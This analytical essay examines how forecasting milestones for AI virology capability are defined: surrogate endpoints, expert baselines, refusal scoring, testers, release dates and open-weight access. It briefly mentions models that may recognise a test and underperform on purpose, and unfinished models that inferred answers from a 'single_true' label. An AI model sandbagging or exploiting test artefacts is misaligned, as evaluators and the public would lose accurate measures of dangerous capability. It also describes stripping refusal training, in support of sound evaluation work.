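SecureBio arranges the evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom; they drew many people into the field but don't persuade sceptics. Tests of AI models come next, followed by real-world uplift studies, with incidents and near misses at the top. Demonstrations, such as a transcript of an alarming conversation with a chatbot, have no tier of their own because SecureBio regards them as a way to present evidence.

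The tiers are broad. SecureBio's second tier includes both a multiple-choice quiz on college virology and a complex task in a simulated research environment, though the complex task is much more convincing. A higher tier also does not guarantee better evidence. An uplift study with too few people, too little time or the wrong sort of participants may fail to detect a real effect. If a government mostly fears trained biologists, a study of novices may provide little evidence about that risk, whatever it finds.

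Forecasting exercises are in the bottom tier of this scheme, alongside expert interviews and arguments from the history of bioweapons. Using a capability milestone to estimate risk therefore combines evidence from two tiers. An evaluator can establish fairly firmly that a model has matched the virologists, but the claim that this makes an epidemic five times as likely rests on judgement. Running the test more carefully would not strengthen that claim.

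### What medicine has learned from substitutes

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. They often cannot wait to see whether patients live longer, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, which is a substitute outcome they can observe sooner. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 17% to 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

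Blood pressure is a good surrogate. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, explains that lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but that trials had amply shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes. New blood pressure drugs therefore only had to be shown to lower it. Irregular heartbeats were a poor surrogate, even though patients who had them after a heart attack were more likely to die. In a randomised trial of drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, more of the treated patients died. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* gives a more recent example, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which lowered blood glucose in a well-run trial but was later withdrawn in the European Union.

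The example of the heart drugs suggests that lowering a model's test score may not reduce biological risk. A developer might train a model to do badly on virology questions and still leave it almost as useful to a determined user as before.

Ellenberg also warns that a surrogate that works for one class of treatment may fail for another that acts differently. Similarly, a virology test that reliably indicated how much chatbots help novices might not do the same for AI agents that plan and run experiments themselves. A treatment can also work without changing the surrogate. One drug protected patients from serious infections without affecting the laboratory markers that researchers had thought explained its benefit. AI could likewise make attacks easier through some ability that no virology test covers.

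Vaccine researchers have a particularly useful surrogate called the correlate of protection, usually a level of antibodies in the blood above which people count as protected. *A threshold method for immunological correlates of protection* explains that once researchers have shown that a vaccine prevents disease and know the threshold, they can study the vaccine in new age groups by measuring antibodies, without another huge trial.

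A correlate of protection can predict protection without causing it. *Immune Biomarkers, Profiles, and Responses* gives the example of rotavirus vaccines, which raise one type of antibody in most recipients, although that antibody does not appear to protect them. However, a correlate must respond to the vaccine and predict the difference in protection between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. People with two copies of a certain gene variant resist HIV, perhaps better than any vaccine could make them, but *Good CoP, bad CoP* says that the variant cannot be a correlate of protection because vaccination does not change it.

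SecureBio wants to use this approach to find "correlates of uplift". Researchers would record in detail how participants used AI during an uplift study, including where it helped them overcome a difficulty and where it failed to help. They would then look for test questions on which models succeed and fail in the same places. If the improvement in test scores from one model to the next matched the improvement in what people achieved, the test could replace the study for the next model, at perhaps a tenth of the cost or less. Developers could also use the test before releasing a model.

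By the vaccine researchers' standard, the VCT does not yet qualify as a correlate of uplift. A correlate has to predict the difference in performance between people who have the model and people who don't, and a high VCT score may show only that a model is good at most things. Showing that the VCT predicts this difference would take several large studies with different models. When SecureBio described the idea, it thought that only one uplift study had been large enough, a trial by the non-profit Active Site. Even if the VCT were proven to predict uplift, its link to epidemics would remain a matter of judgement, because uplift studies count who completes a laboratory task, whereas vaccine researchers can count who falls ill.

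One reader of SecureBio's post questioned how much a correlate would add. Once one model has been shown to help novices, its successors presumably will too, and the important question becomes whether safeguards work. But the size of the help also matters. Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.7% if a quarter of novices with AI could complete the core laboratory tasks, and at 1.3% if half could.

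## Which human experts the model must match

A model can "match experts" by equalling the average or median expert, a given percentile of experts, the consensus of a group, a team, or the best of several teams. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), models reached some of these thresholds more than a year apart.

| Whom the model had to match or beat | A model that did it |
|---|---|
| The median virologist | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024 |
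| 94% of virologists | OpenAI's o3, by April 2025 |
| The best of five teams | OpenAI's o3, by April 2025 |
| Every virologist | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by April 2026 |

The results against individual experts come from SecureBio, the last from its 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The answer key, a consensus of a few virologists, could also serve as an expert standard, but a model would have to score 100% to match it, and o3 got fewer than half of the questions right.

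The order of the last two rows is odd. A team ought to do better than most of its members, yet o3 matched the best team about a year before SecureBio reported a model beating every individual. A few high individual scores were probably luck, because each person answered only some of the questions. Different people may also have taken part, and some virologists may be outstanding in their own field.

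### One virologist at a time

For the individual baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions about methods in which they had declared expertise, so that nobody lost points for never having used a technique. The virologists had not written or reviewed the questions they received, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource, including the internet, except AI models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). At that pace the full test would take one person 80 to 160 hours, which is presumably why people answered only part of it.

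The virologists' average of 22.1% covers only the questions matched to each of them, so it is not quite comparable with o3's score of 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio's percentiles are fairer because they compare the model with each virologist on the same questions.

SecureBio and AI Frontiers give percentiles of 53, 67, 75, 81, 89 and 94 for six models. The smallest panel that could produce all six figures is 36 people. If the panel had 36 people, o3 beat 34 of them and could beat anywhere from about 82% to 98% of similar virologists.

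On a short test, equally good experts can get very different scores by luck. Suppose, as an invented example, that 36 virologists would each get 22% right in the long run, and each answers ten questions. The standard error of one person's score, which measures how far it typically strays from the long-run figure, is the square root of 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 10, or about 13 percentage points. About three of the virologists would get every question wrong, and one or two would score at least 50%. A model with a long-run score of 44% would be twice as accurate as any of them, but on a ten-question test it would outscore only about 80% of them. The rest would tie with it or beat it by luck.

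Small samples can therefore make a strong model's percentile too low as well as too high. The group's average is much more reliable than the percentile. In the example, the average has a standard error of about two points, so a gap like the one between o3 and the average virologist is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, the model outscored every expert except one on World Class Biology, a test of very rare knowledge. That expert had answered only two questions, and SecureBio still put the model in the 100th percentile. That seems sensible, but a forecasting question on whether a model would "beat every expert" could have led to a dispute over that one person. The resolution criteria should set a minimum number of test questions an expert must answer to count.

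### How good a score of 22% is

Zhang and colleagues confirm that the VCT's marking is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and people and models had to identify all the correct ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. Novices with the internet but no AI scored 5%.

Suppose, again for illustration, that every question has five statements and that a virologist is equally likely to judge each one correctly. To score 22%, the virologist must judge about 74% of single statements correctly, while o3 must judge about 85% correctly to score 44%. o3 is then twice as likely as the virologist to get a whole question right, but its advantage on single statements is much smaller.

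The "twice as good" version has been more popular. *Llms outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) uses it to describe o3's result on the questions without images. Experts averaged 21.1% on those questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so the gap is not only due to models being better at reading images.

If three of the imaginary virologists voted on every statement and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 83% of the time and the group would score about 40%, close to o3's score. Voting would help real virologists less because they share training and blind spots. Even so, a model that is "twice as good as an expert" may have much the same ability as a few experts conferring.

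SecureBio likewise compares asking a model to consulting a crowd of virologists. Because the answer key is a consensus, the test favours a crowd over any single virologist.

### The best of five teams

The virologists who set the individual baseline could use a web browser but could not ask colleagues, which made the baseline somewhat unrealistic and easier to beat than a working laboratory would be. A SecureBio virologist recalls that troubleshooting during a PhD often meant showing pictures of cells or gels to several colleagues, each of whom had spent years on variations of one technique.

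In March 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $37,000 grant to study how a group of experts would do on the VCT. *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (Open Philanthropy, 2025) argues that comparing new models with people working together helps put the models' abilities in context.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the comparison in which o3 matched the top team does not give the teams' sizes, time limits or pay. If the grant paid for the whole study, each of the five teams cost at most $7,400. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would pay four people for 18 hours each. At the pace of the individual baseline, such a team could have answered several dozen of the test's 322 questions. The best team presumably scored near o3's 43.8%, about double the average for individuals, unless its questions were much easier or harder than the rest of the test.

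Choosing the best of several teams also raises the score the model must match, through luck alone. Suppose five equally good teams would each score 35% in the long run, and each answers a different set of 50 questions. The standard error of a team's score is just under seven points. The highest of five such scores is on average about 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the winning team will typically score about 43%. With 20 teams, the winner would typically score almost 48%, even though the teams are no more skilled. Luck would matter less if all the teams answered the same questions, because an unusually hard set would lower every team's score.

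A question that says only "the best team of virologists" therefore leaves the threshold open. The survey set the number of teams at five. Beating the best of five is harder than beating a typical team, which makes o3's result more impressive. But the result could easily have gone the other way. On a fresh set of questions, the winning team would probably be less lucky, but another team might get lucky and beat o3.

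The wording also matters when a result is this close. The experts estimated a 1.5% risk on the assumption that a model had matched the top team, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform it. A tie would meet only the first condition. The institute also describes o3's opponents as "a group of top-performing virologists", which could mean a team of the best individuals. Such a team would be much harder to match than the best of five ordinary teams.

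### Who took the test and how hard they tried

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological tests. Much of its advice on human baselines draws on 2025 guidance by Wei and others. Researchers should work out beforehand how many people they need for a reliable comparison. They should report the experts' fields, how they found the experts, the uncertainty in both the human and model scores, and any differences between the human and model tests, such as a shorter version for people.

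The word "expert" can cover a wide range of experience. SecureBio required the virologists who wrote the VCT to have only a year of graduate research experience. If the people in the baseline had similar experience, some were probably still doctoral students. They could be excellent at a technique they used every week, but a forecaster who reads "expert virologist" may picture the head of a laboratory.

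Effort is harder to check. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people, like models, can score below their true ability if they have too little time, the wrong tools or no reason to try. If the human baseline is too low, the model looks more dangerous than it is. In their invented example of good reporting, experts earn $200 an hour, with bonuses for scores above 60%, 70% and 80%, and rate their own effort afterwards.

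Bonuses also give people a reason to consult a chatbot in secret. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the novices on their written tasks by the hour, without bonuses, so these novices, they argue, had little incentive to cheat. Secret chatbot use probably wasn't a serious problem among the VCT's experts. When SecureBio asked some of them whether they used language models in their work, all of them said no. Virologists recruited for a new baseline in 2026 probably wouldn't all give that answer.

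Unequal time limits can also skew a comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored 27.7% on the VCT, above the expert virologists' 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, three to six times as long as the experts. Extra time cannot explain most of the novices' success, because other novices had the same 90 minutes without AI and did very badly. It may well explain why they outscored the experts, who might have gained more than 5.5 points if they had also had 90 minutes per question.

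### The same skill on other tests

In spring 2025, whether AI matched experts at laboratory troubleshooting depended on the test. On ProtocolQA, a troubleshooting test in the LAB-Bench collection of biology research tasks, o3 scored 78% and experts averaged 79%, according to AI Frontiers. On BioLP-bench, a harder test of laboratory protocols, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%. A question asking whether AI matched experts on either test would have narrowly resolved "no" while o3 was far ahead of the average virologist on the VCT.

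OpenAI also uses ProtocolQA, but its report on o3 describes a version that replaces the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic, as McCaslin and colleagues note. OpenAI has since given an expert baseline of 54%, and its GPT-5.3 Codex scored ten points lower in 2026. The 78% and 79% probably come from the original multiple-choice version. If so, o3 practically tied with experts on that version, while a later model scored well below them on the open-ended one. Some of the difference may be due to different experts. It is also much easier to recognise the right fix for a failed experiment in a list than to think of it.

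Results also differ within LAB-Bench, where Justen found that several models matched or exceeded experts on questions about planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA. SecureBio's tests do not all use the same human threshold. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* compares AI agents that write scripts for biology tasks with the median expert rather than the best team. "Expert level" can therefore mean quite different things on two of these tests, even when the same organisation wrote both.

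Some developers report no human score. McCaslin and colleagues accept this when a human baseline would be illegal, too expensive or uninformative, provided that the developer explains why and offers another comparison. That comparison is often an earlier model. If every developer shows only that its new model is about as capable as the last one, the level people regard as normal could rise with each release and pass that of the experts without anyone noticing.

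A demanding human baseline can also make a model look safer than it is. AI Frontiers objects that companies have begun to set thresholds for concern that real virologists would not reach. A virologist who scores 22% on the VCT may know enough to be dangerous, so scoring below the best team does not show that a model with a score of 30% is safe.

Different conclusions need different thresholds. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish scores that "rule in" a dangerous ability from scores that "rule out" one. Beating the best of five teams is fairly good evidence that a model can troubleshoot like an expert, but losing to that team is little evidence that it can't. To rule the ability out, a developer should show that the model does worse than people who clearly lack it, such as undergraduates, on a test that is easier than the real work.

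### Which comparison fits which attacker

A novice needs advice that is right often enough, whether or not the model giving it would outperform a professor. The natural comparison is with the help a novice would otherwise have, which for many people is a web search. On the VCT, that means comparing o3's 44% with the 5% scored by novices using only the internet. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices did much worse with the models than the best models did on their own, so even this comparison shows what the model knows rather than how much a novice would learn from it.

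How often a coach must be right depends on how far a mistake sets the novice back. If the novice can tell quickly that advice has failed and can easily try again, a coach who is right 22% of the time will need four or five attempts on average, one who is right 44% of the time will need two or three, and either might be good enough. This assumes fresh advice each time, whereas a model may simply repeat its error. But if a mistake wastes months, or the novice cannot tell that anything went wrong, even the better coach may be too unreliable. A fixed percentage of correct answers would suit this threat better than any comparison with experts, but somebody would first have to find out what percentage is enough.

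A trained biologist gains only from what they don't already know. The percentile results come closest to measuring this, since they compare the model with people tested in their own specialities, but they don't show whether the model and the expert get the same questions right. A model that scores 22%, the same as the biologist, is useless to them if it gets the same questions right. If it gets entirely different questions right, it could raise the biologist's score to 44%, provided the biologist could tell whose answer to trust.

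The most useful figure for this threat would be the model's score on the questions that each expert got wrong. SecureBio should be able to calculate it, because it has the model's and the experts' answers to the same questions. Tests of rare knowledge can also provide evidence. SecureBio designed World Class Biology around knowledge that only a handful of leading experts possess, so a good score there suggests that even a specialist could learn something from the model. A specialist may also need help outside their own field, where their score on the VCT's matched questions would overstate what they know.

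The comparison with teams is most relevant to people who have no team. A state weapons programme can hire virologists to work together, so a model that only equals a few of them adds little. A lone attacker or a small group could use the model in place of experts they could never have recruited. The best-of-five threshold is therefore a reasonable sign that a small group could have expert advice on hand.

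However, the threshold was a late warning about novices. If advice as good as the median virologist's is enough to help novices, models had been able to give it since February 2024, ten months before the Forecasting Research Institute began asking experts when AI would beat the best team.

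## Which model, tools and effort count towards the result

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has three published scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 55.8% and 63.1% from the company's own testing and 57.8% from SecureBio's. The scores differ largely because of how each tester treated questions the model refused to answer.

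Gaps like these can decide a forecasting question. Suppose a question asked when an AI model would first score at least 61% on the VCT. xAI reported 61% for Grok 4.1 Thinking in November 2025, which would have settled it. If xAI's results didn't count, OpenAI's 63.1% would have settled it about ten months later. If only SecureBio's results counted, the question would still have been open, because the highest score SecureBio had seen was 57.8%.

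### Prompts, tools and thinking time

The prompt is the simplest thing to vary. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the same standing instructions it gives the public version. An evaluator could instead write instructions specifically for the VCT, or give the model relevant papers to read first.

Tools can make a much bigger difference. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives xAI's reported results on a test of 2,500 academic questions. Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% in a version that uses several AI agents. Google's Gemini Pro scored 26.9% with tools, so Grok 4 beat that score only when it also had tools.

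The virologists in the VCT's human baseline could use the internet, so a model without web search is at a disadvantage. But searching might also lead a model to the test's answers.

Some evaluators run the model inside agent software, often called a harness, which lets it work in many steps and check its results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* specifies that this OpenAI model scored about 54% on the VCT without Codex, OpenAI's programming harness. A harness probably matters less for a written question than for a long task on a computer.

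Most recent models also work through a problem before answering, and users can often choose how much effort the model spends. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 at the "xhigh" setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots each model's scores at several levels of effort instead of giving a single number. This is more informative, but the writer of a forecasting question has to pick one level. The highest seems the natural choice for the VCT, since an attacker with one important question could probably afford it.

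An evaluator can also train the model further before testing it. Extra training on virology might raise the score, and if the resolution criteria allow such training, a company could reach the milestone with a model that is good at little else. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. These versions don't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35, and OpenAI put the higher figure in its table.

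SecureBio uses identical configurations for the models on its public dashboard. That makes the comparison fair, but a configuration that suits one model may produce weaker results from another. OpenAI tried various prompts and kinds of software on GPT-6 Astra but still describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### One attempt or ten

SecureBio averages its VCT scores over at least ten runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, a margin that presumably covers only the variation between runs. The score would typically shift by almost three points on a different set of 322 equally hard questions, so whether a model passes a 53% threshold depends partly on which questions SecureBio happened to include.

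Other ways of counting attempts can give very different scores. For example, a model might always get 40% of the questions right, always get another 30% wrong, and get each of the remaining 30% right on two attempts in five. Its average score would be 52%, but with ten attempts at every question it would get about 70% right at least once and only 40% right every time.

The 70% score is hard to use without an answer key, because people in a laboratory might have to try all ten answers. They could instead take the model's most frequent answer, which could score well above 52% if the wrong answers varied and the right one kept recurring.

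### Pictures, text and the form of the answer

The 61% for Grok 4.1 comes from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). xAI removed the safeguards and used only the 101 of the VCT's 322 questions that have no images. It tested the Thinking version, which reasons before it responds, not the faster version released alongside it. The card does not specify the number of attempts or whether the model had tools.

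xAI set the result beside the human baseline of 22%, which includes questions with images. This makes little difference to the comparison with people, since experts did about equally well on the text-only questions. It makes a large difference to the comparison with other models. Grok 4.1 appears to be nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which took the full test five months later. But if Grok 4.1 had also taken the full test, it would have needed to get 48% of the image questions right just to equal GPT-5.5.

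Grok 4.1 may well have done worse than that. It scored 34% on FigQA, a test of interpreting figures from biology papers, while human experts scored 77%. The 61% is also less precise than a score on the full test, with a standard error of about five percentage points if each text question counted once.

The form of the answer can matter even more. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) reports 79.6% on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra on a test with the same name. OpenAI made its version by rewriting 108 multiple-choice questions, while SpaceXAI asks the model for the single most important mistake in a protocol. The two models' scores are much closer on the VCT, so the nearly twofold gap on ProtocolQA probably comes more from the questions or the marking than from the models.

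Marking could distort VCT scores just as badly. A tester who gave partial credit instead of using SecureBio's all-or-nothing marking could report a far higher score for the same answers.

### What to do with refusals

A model may refuse a question because its developer trained it to, or a separate filter may block the question or the answer. OpenAI switched off its biological filters while SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. The model answered every question on the VCT and scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken it. This score measures what the model could answer without the filters, and an ordinary customer may have obtained less with them on.

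In SecureBio's related test on especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the questions, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 refused 35%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. To compare these models, an evaluator needs a rule for how to count refusals.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 65% of those right, or 26 questions.

| How the tester treats the 60 refusals | Score |
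|---|---|
| As wrong answers (the raw score) | 26% |
| Leaves them out (the refusal-corrected score) | 65% |
| As right answers | 86% |

The refusal-corrected score is subject to selection bias because the model's refusals determine which questions count. The model probably refuses the questions that look most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. If the refused questions concern obscure techniques and the model would get only 30% of them right, its score on the whole test would be 44%. If it would get 80% of them right, its score would be 74%. The 65% is correct for the whole test only if the model would do equally well on the questions it refused.

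The bias also affects comparisons with people. A model that answers only routine questions may beat experts who also had to answer the difficult ones. Comparing them on the questions both answered is fairer, but there may be few of these. On a test as long as the VCT, a model that refused 90% of the questions would leave about 32, and a score of 65% on those would have a standard error of more than eight points. Running the test ten times wouldn't solve this if the model answered the same 32 questions each time.

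The way refusals are scored can change which model comes out ahead. On World Class Biology, SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 had a refusal-corrected score of 57.2%, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions. If refusals counted as wrong, it would score about 48%, and GPT-5.5 at least 50.6%.

OpenAI reports the raw score and a score that counts refusals as correct, as a cautious upper limit on ability. On its 60-question test of tacit knowledge, GPT-6 Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63%), below the experts' 80%. Its score rises to 90% if refusals count as correct and to 86% if they are excluded.

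The upper limit is sensible for deciding whether to keep safeguards, but it would make a poor milestone because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training. A forecaster could mistake such a jump for greater ability.

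Deciding what counts as a refusal can also be hard. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a protein-design task and then supplied much of the answer. On one task, every run included a refusal, but the model still earned marks. SecureBio leaves such runs out of its refusal-corrected scores, even though the user would have received useful help.

A forecasting question about ability could use a helpful-only version of the model, if the developer provides one. Otherwise it could use the refusal-corrected score, but only for models that answer most of the test. SecureBio's charts use a paler colour for the scores of models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, and a question writer could reject those scores.

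### The same test with different testers

These are the main scores that developers and SecureBio have reported on the VCT since late 2025.

| Model | Tester and date | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | xAI, November 2025 | 61% | Text-only questions, safeguards off |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, April 2026 | 52.0% | Full test, filters off, no refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, July 2026 | 55.5% | 350 questions |
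| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio, mid-2026 | 53.5% | Best version tested, filters off |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI, mid-2026 | 67.4% | High effort, safeguards off |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 55.8% | Refusals counted as wrong |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 63.1% | Refusals counted as right |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio, September 2026 | 57.8% | Refusals left out, filters off |

Grok 4.6 has the highest score, but it is hard to compare with the others. SpaceXAI describes the VCT as a test with images but does not say whether Grok 4.6 answered the image questions, which the company left out when it tested Grok 4.1.

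OpenAI's two scores for GPT-6 Astra imply that the model refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding those questions, as SecureBio does, would make OpenAI's result about 60.2%. That is still 2.4 points above SecureBio's figure, so something other than refusals must also differ, such as the prompt, the effort setting or the version of the model.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, part of the gap may come from the questions, since OpenAI used 350 from SecureBio and the VCT has 322. If the other 28 were added to the same test, the model would have had to get about 22 of them right to account for the whole gap. That is possible only if they were much easier than the rest.

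SecureBio's own results are the most consistent record of progress. Its highest score rose from 43.8% for o3 in April 2025 to 52.0% a year later and 57.8% in September 2026. The newest model it has assessed is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes across its biology tests and no distinct improvement in ability.

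### Which version, and on which date

One product name can cover several models. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna but kept the July versions in Codex. A question that named only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would therefore have covered two different models that were in use at the same time.

Safeguards can also change while the underlying model stays the same. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters off rarely refused requests on one of SecureBio's most hazardous tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. A raw score on that test could have fallen to zero within days without any change in the model's knowledge.

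Evaluators often test models that nobody outside the company can use yet. Counting these results brings the milestone forward, which makes sense if the forecaster wants to know how fast AI is advancing. If the worry is that the model itself will help an attacker, the relevant date is when people can use it. The question should still define "released", because access can be limited. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26, 2026, before making it widely available. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a life sciences model that the company provides through "trust-based access".

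Results may also appear well after the test. SecureBio gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report to OpenAI on November 13, but published its summary only on December 2. A question that closed at the end of November would have covered the test but not the published result. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20. If a question goes by the model's release date, a score published in August can decide the outcome for July, after forecasters thought that period was over.

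### Leaked answers and outside testers

A model that saw the answers during training could pass a test without having the skill it measures. SecureBio puts canary strings, which are distinctive sequences of characters, into its tests and looks for questions that have leaked onto the internet. It also keeps some questions entirely private. If a model did much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, SecureBio would suspect a leak.

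SecureBio forbids companies from training on its tests. But OpenAI and xAI ran the VCT themselves, so they presumably have its answers, and outsiders must trust them to keep the answers out of their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the VCT and 57.7% on a second version, VCT-v2. If most of the questions in VCT-v2 are new, the similar scores are fairly good evidence against a serious leak.

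A test's software can also reveal part of the answer. OpenAI retired a protein test partly because some unfinished versions of a model had inferred from a label containing "single_true" that each question had exactly one correct option.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and underperform, which would delay the milestone without making the model any less capable.

A developer may want a low score if it fears new rules, or a high one if it sells to biologists. OpenAI doesn't appear to have understated its models' scores on the VCT. It reported a higher score than SecureBio did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and also for GPT-6 Astra when both left out refusals. That may just be because OpenAI's staff know better how to get good answers from their own models.

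Companies can also draw very different conclusions from scores on the same test. OpenAI treats 31% on the VCT as a sign of concern, based on its estimate of what the 80th-percentile virologist would score. SpaceXAI reported 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and still judged the model below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge. If a question resolves on a company's own risk rating, the result may depend more on where the company set its thresholds than on the model.

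SecureBio chooses its own methods and never accepts funding that depends on the results. It discloses when a company pays the cost of an assessment. The company can read the report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it cannot remove unfavourable findings. However, SecureBio needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model or switch off its filters, so a question that requires such a test could stay unresolved because the company declined to provide access.

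### How the rules move the date

The most lenient question would accept the highest score from any tester, using any tools and any version of the model. It would resolve early, partly because luck contributes to the highest of many scores, as it does to the best score among five teams of virologists.

The strictest question would require an outside body to test the public version of a model with every safeguard on, and would count refusals as wrong answers. It might never resolve "yes", even if models could answer virology questions far better than any expert, because developers could keep making them refuse. A "no" would then be good news about safeguards, but forecasters could easily mistake it for a sign that AI had stopped improving at biology.

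For a question meant to give warning, resolving somewhat early is probably better than resolving late. But forecasters should account for the lenient criteria when they estimate how much the milestone would raise the risk. If they estimate a 1.5% risk for a model that reliably beats virologists, they should not apply that figure to a model with one lucky result on the text-only questions.

A reasonable compromise might be to ask whether SecureBio will publish an average score of at least 65% over ten runs of the full VCT by a certain date. The test would use the highest effort setting with the filters off, and the model would have to be available to the public by the same date. The score would leave out refusals, as long as the model answered at least three quarters of the questions. SecureBio's dashboard could settle the question, but SecureBio keeps updating it, so the criteria should specify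 whether a later correction counts and what happens if SecureBio stops running the test.

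## Who can use the model: open weights and restricted access

The danger signaled by a score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) depends partly on who can use the model, so four milestones with the same score can signal different levels of danger.

| The model that reaches the score | Who could misuse it | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Staff, outside testers, or a thief | Yes, unless someone has stolen a copy |
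| Closed, with safeguards | Customers who get past the safeguards | Yes, for one customer or all of them |
| Closed, for vetted users | A dishonest user, or someone with that user's login | Yes, and the developer knows whom it approved |
| Open-weight | Anyone with suitable computers | No |

The same model can move from one row to another when access to it changes. GPT-5.5 was unreleased when SecureBio tested it in early April 2026, and OpenAI released it to customers on April 23, according to Epoch AI's database.

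SecureBio's biologists also spent about 22 hours talking to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The models usually gave only general direction on risky subjects. SecureBio thought this would limit their value to novices but might still help experienced scientists. It did not systematically test how well the safeguards would hold against a determined user, so it is unclear how much help a malicious customer could get.

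Vetting lets a developer offer more help to people it trusts. OpenAI has given its life sciences model GPT-Rosalind to vetted biodefence partners, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (June 5, 2026). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model and putting it in a separate database that only trusted users can consult. Either way, far fewer people can misuse the model, but a dishonest user with access may get more from it than from the public version.

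Withdrawing access to a model stops further help from it, although it cannot undo what a user has already learned. The US government was able to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 because the company still controlled them. Nobody can withdraw access to weights that people have already downloaded. Some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

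Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The largest open-weight models have trillions of parameters and will not run on a home computer. An attacker could rent computers or use a company that hosts the model, but that company might notice what the attacker was doing.

### How open-weight models score in biology

Published VCT results for open-weight models are scarce. The most informative come from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study OpenAI carried out before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. To estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model, the researchers trained a copy to comply with every request and to do as well as possible in biology. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

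On four SecureBio tests, including the VCT, the modified model scored on average about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3, and three to five points better than R1-0528, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the gaps on the VCT were close to these averages, R1-0528 would have scored about 39% to 41%, nearly double the average virologist's 22%. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, six weeks after OpenAI released o3, so an open-weight model had probably outscored the average virologist on the VCT by then, though an average over four tests is weak evidence about any one of them.

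The modified gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Asking it many times and taking the most common answer did not help.

When OpenAI tested the model on long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version outscored the experts. A forecasting question about an open-weight model should therefore specify whether modified versions count. If they do, a model can reach a milestone long after its release, when somebody finds a better way to train it.

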